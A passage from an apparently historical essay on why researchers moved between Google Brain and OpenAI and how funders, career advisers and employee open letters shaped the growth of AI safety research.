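Researchers also moved from OpenAI to Google Brain. Brown, Olsson and Goodfellow all came to Google Brain after working at OpenAI, and Brown had co-written the 2017 study in which people taught agents by comparing video clips. The same small group of researchers moved between laboratories that often collaborated.

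Moving to a company that emphasised safety did not always lead to more safety research. After returning to OpenAI, Brown was the first author of the 2020 paper on GPT-3, a language model far larger than its predecessors, and Amodei helped lead the project. Most people would classify the paper as capabilities research, though both men may have believed that researchers had to build powerful models to learn how to make them safe.

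The table leaves out people who stayed and people who went on to other subjects. Been Kim, who led the work on testing for concepts, continued her interpretability research at Google after the merger with DeepMind. Dan Mané, the third Brain author on the 2016 agenda, left to work on SourceCred, a system for rewarding contributors to open-source software. In 2021 Gilmer was first author on a paper about why training large networks becomes unstable, which mainly matters to people who want to train them faster. A researcher could therefore write several safety papers at Brain without permanently changing direction.

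Geoffrey Hinton changed his mind much later. He left Google in May 2023, at 75, saying he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without considering how it would affect the company. He had come to think that machines might surpass people much sooner than he had expected, largely because of progress in language models. His departure received far more attention than Amodei's, but it came seven years after the agenda and had little to do with the failures Amodei described.

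### Pay, computing and freedom

Researchers who changed employers could have had ordinary reasons, such as pay. OpenAI was a non-profit, but it paid well. The New York Times reported in 2018 that OpenAI had paid Ilya Sutskever more than $1.9 million in 2016, and Goodfellow more than $800,000 although he had joined only in March. Both had come from Google. Sutskever told the newspaper that he had turned down offers several times as large, so pay was not the deciding factor, at least for him. Pay was one of the attractions of machine learning for junior staff such as Olsson, by her own account, but it was not a reason to prefer a safety team to any other.

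Computing power is a weak explanation for leaving Google, which had far more of it than a new non-profit. It could still have mattered to people who wanted to use a large share of a company's computers for one model, as a small group could at OpenAI, particularly after Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019. This might help explain why Brown worked there on GPT-3. It fits Olah less well, since his studies of image classifiers needed much less computing power.

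The freedom to choose and publish research mattered most for Gebru and Mitchell. They left after the dispute over "Stochastic Parrots", and Gebru set up an institute independent of large technology companies. Amodei, Olah and Brown had already left by then, so the dispute can't have been their reason. Jeff Dean had described Brain as a place where researchers set their own agendas, and the 2016 paper is evidence that he was largely right. But although Amodei was free to work on safety at Google, he had to gather collaborators from other teams and institutions, whereas at OpenAI he led a whole safety team.

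### Funders and career advisers

Shazeda Ahmed and her colleagues proposed a broader explanation in "Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety" (2024). They argued that AI safety grew out of overlapping communities concerned with the long-term future of humanity and with effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most useful ways to do good. These communities sustained the field through online forums, career advice, forecasts, research and prize competitions. Their members brought their ideas to jobs throughout industry, universities and policy organisations. On this view, the number of safety researchers rose partly because organisations recruited and paid them, regardless of the experimental results.

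In 2015, the Future of Life Institute distributed about $7 million, mostly donated by Elon Musk, among 37 projects. In March 2017, Open Philanthropy promised OpenAI $30 million over three years. Its public grant notice disclosed that Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, shared a house with Amodei and Christiano and was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The two researchers were also Open Philanthropy's technical advisers. The disclosure shows how few people connected the funder and the laboratory, though it doesn't make the grant a bad one.

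Ziegler is the clearest example of someone who entered the field this way. He told Wiblin and Harris that he came to AI safety through effective altruism. He took leave from his Stanford doctorate after two weeks, partly because he had no research plan of his own that he thought would make much difference. He asked Amodei how to prepare for OpenAI, spent about six weeks reading papers and reproducing their algorithms with a housemate, and got the job. Olsson's guide presented his preparation as a model for others and suggested that people who had to quit their jobs to study could apply for a grant from the effective altruism movement.

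80,000 Hours had a financial reason to publicise such stories. In the introduction to the interview, Wiblin asked listeners to report any career changes they had made, because donors needed to know about them to keep funding the organisation. 80,000 Hours is therefore more likely to have recorded people it influenced than people who reached the same jobs without its help.

Funders also paid for some of the evidence about opinion in the field. Open Philanthropy supported both the 2016 and the 2019 surveys, and the Future of Life Institute supported the first. There is no obvious sign of distortion, since the questionnaires are public and the 2016 result about Russell's problem did little to help the funders' cause. But a funder with a stake in the results can still affect which questions researchers ask repeatedly.

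Outside funding explains the shift at Google Brain less well than it does in the wider field. Google paid its researchers' salaries, and Sculley and his colleagues wrote about technical debt because unreliable systems cost the company time and money. Goodfellow gave security and scientific curiosity as his reasons. Outside funders were in contact with Amodei and his co-authors and paid for part of Christiano's work. But Christian Szegedy had discovered adversarial examples before most of this money existed.

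### Employees and open letters

By July 2026, concern about AI had spread to far more people inside the industry. "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter about the speed of AI development, launched with signatures from more than 1,100 employees of AI companies. Google Brain had only about a hundred members in 2016.

The comparison exaggerates the change, because the companies had grown so much that 1,100 people may have been a small share of their employees. Signing a letter also takes much less effort than a year of experiments or a change of job. In the 2019 survey, 31 percent of researchers said they would resign, or threaten to, if their organisation decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons. In response to Project Maven, a less extreme case, thousands of Google employees signed the protest letter, but only about a dozen resigned.
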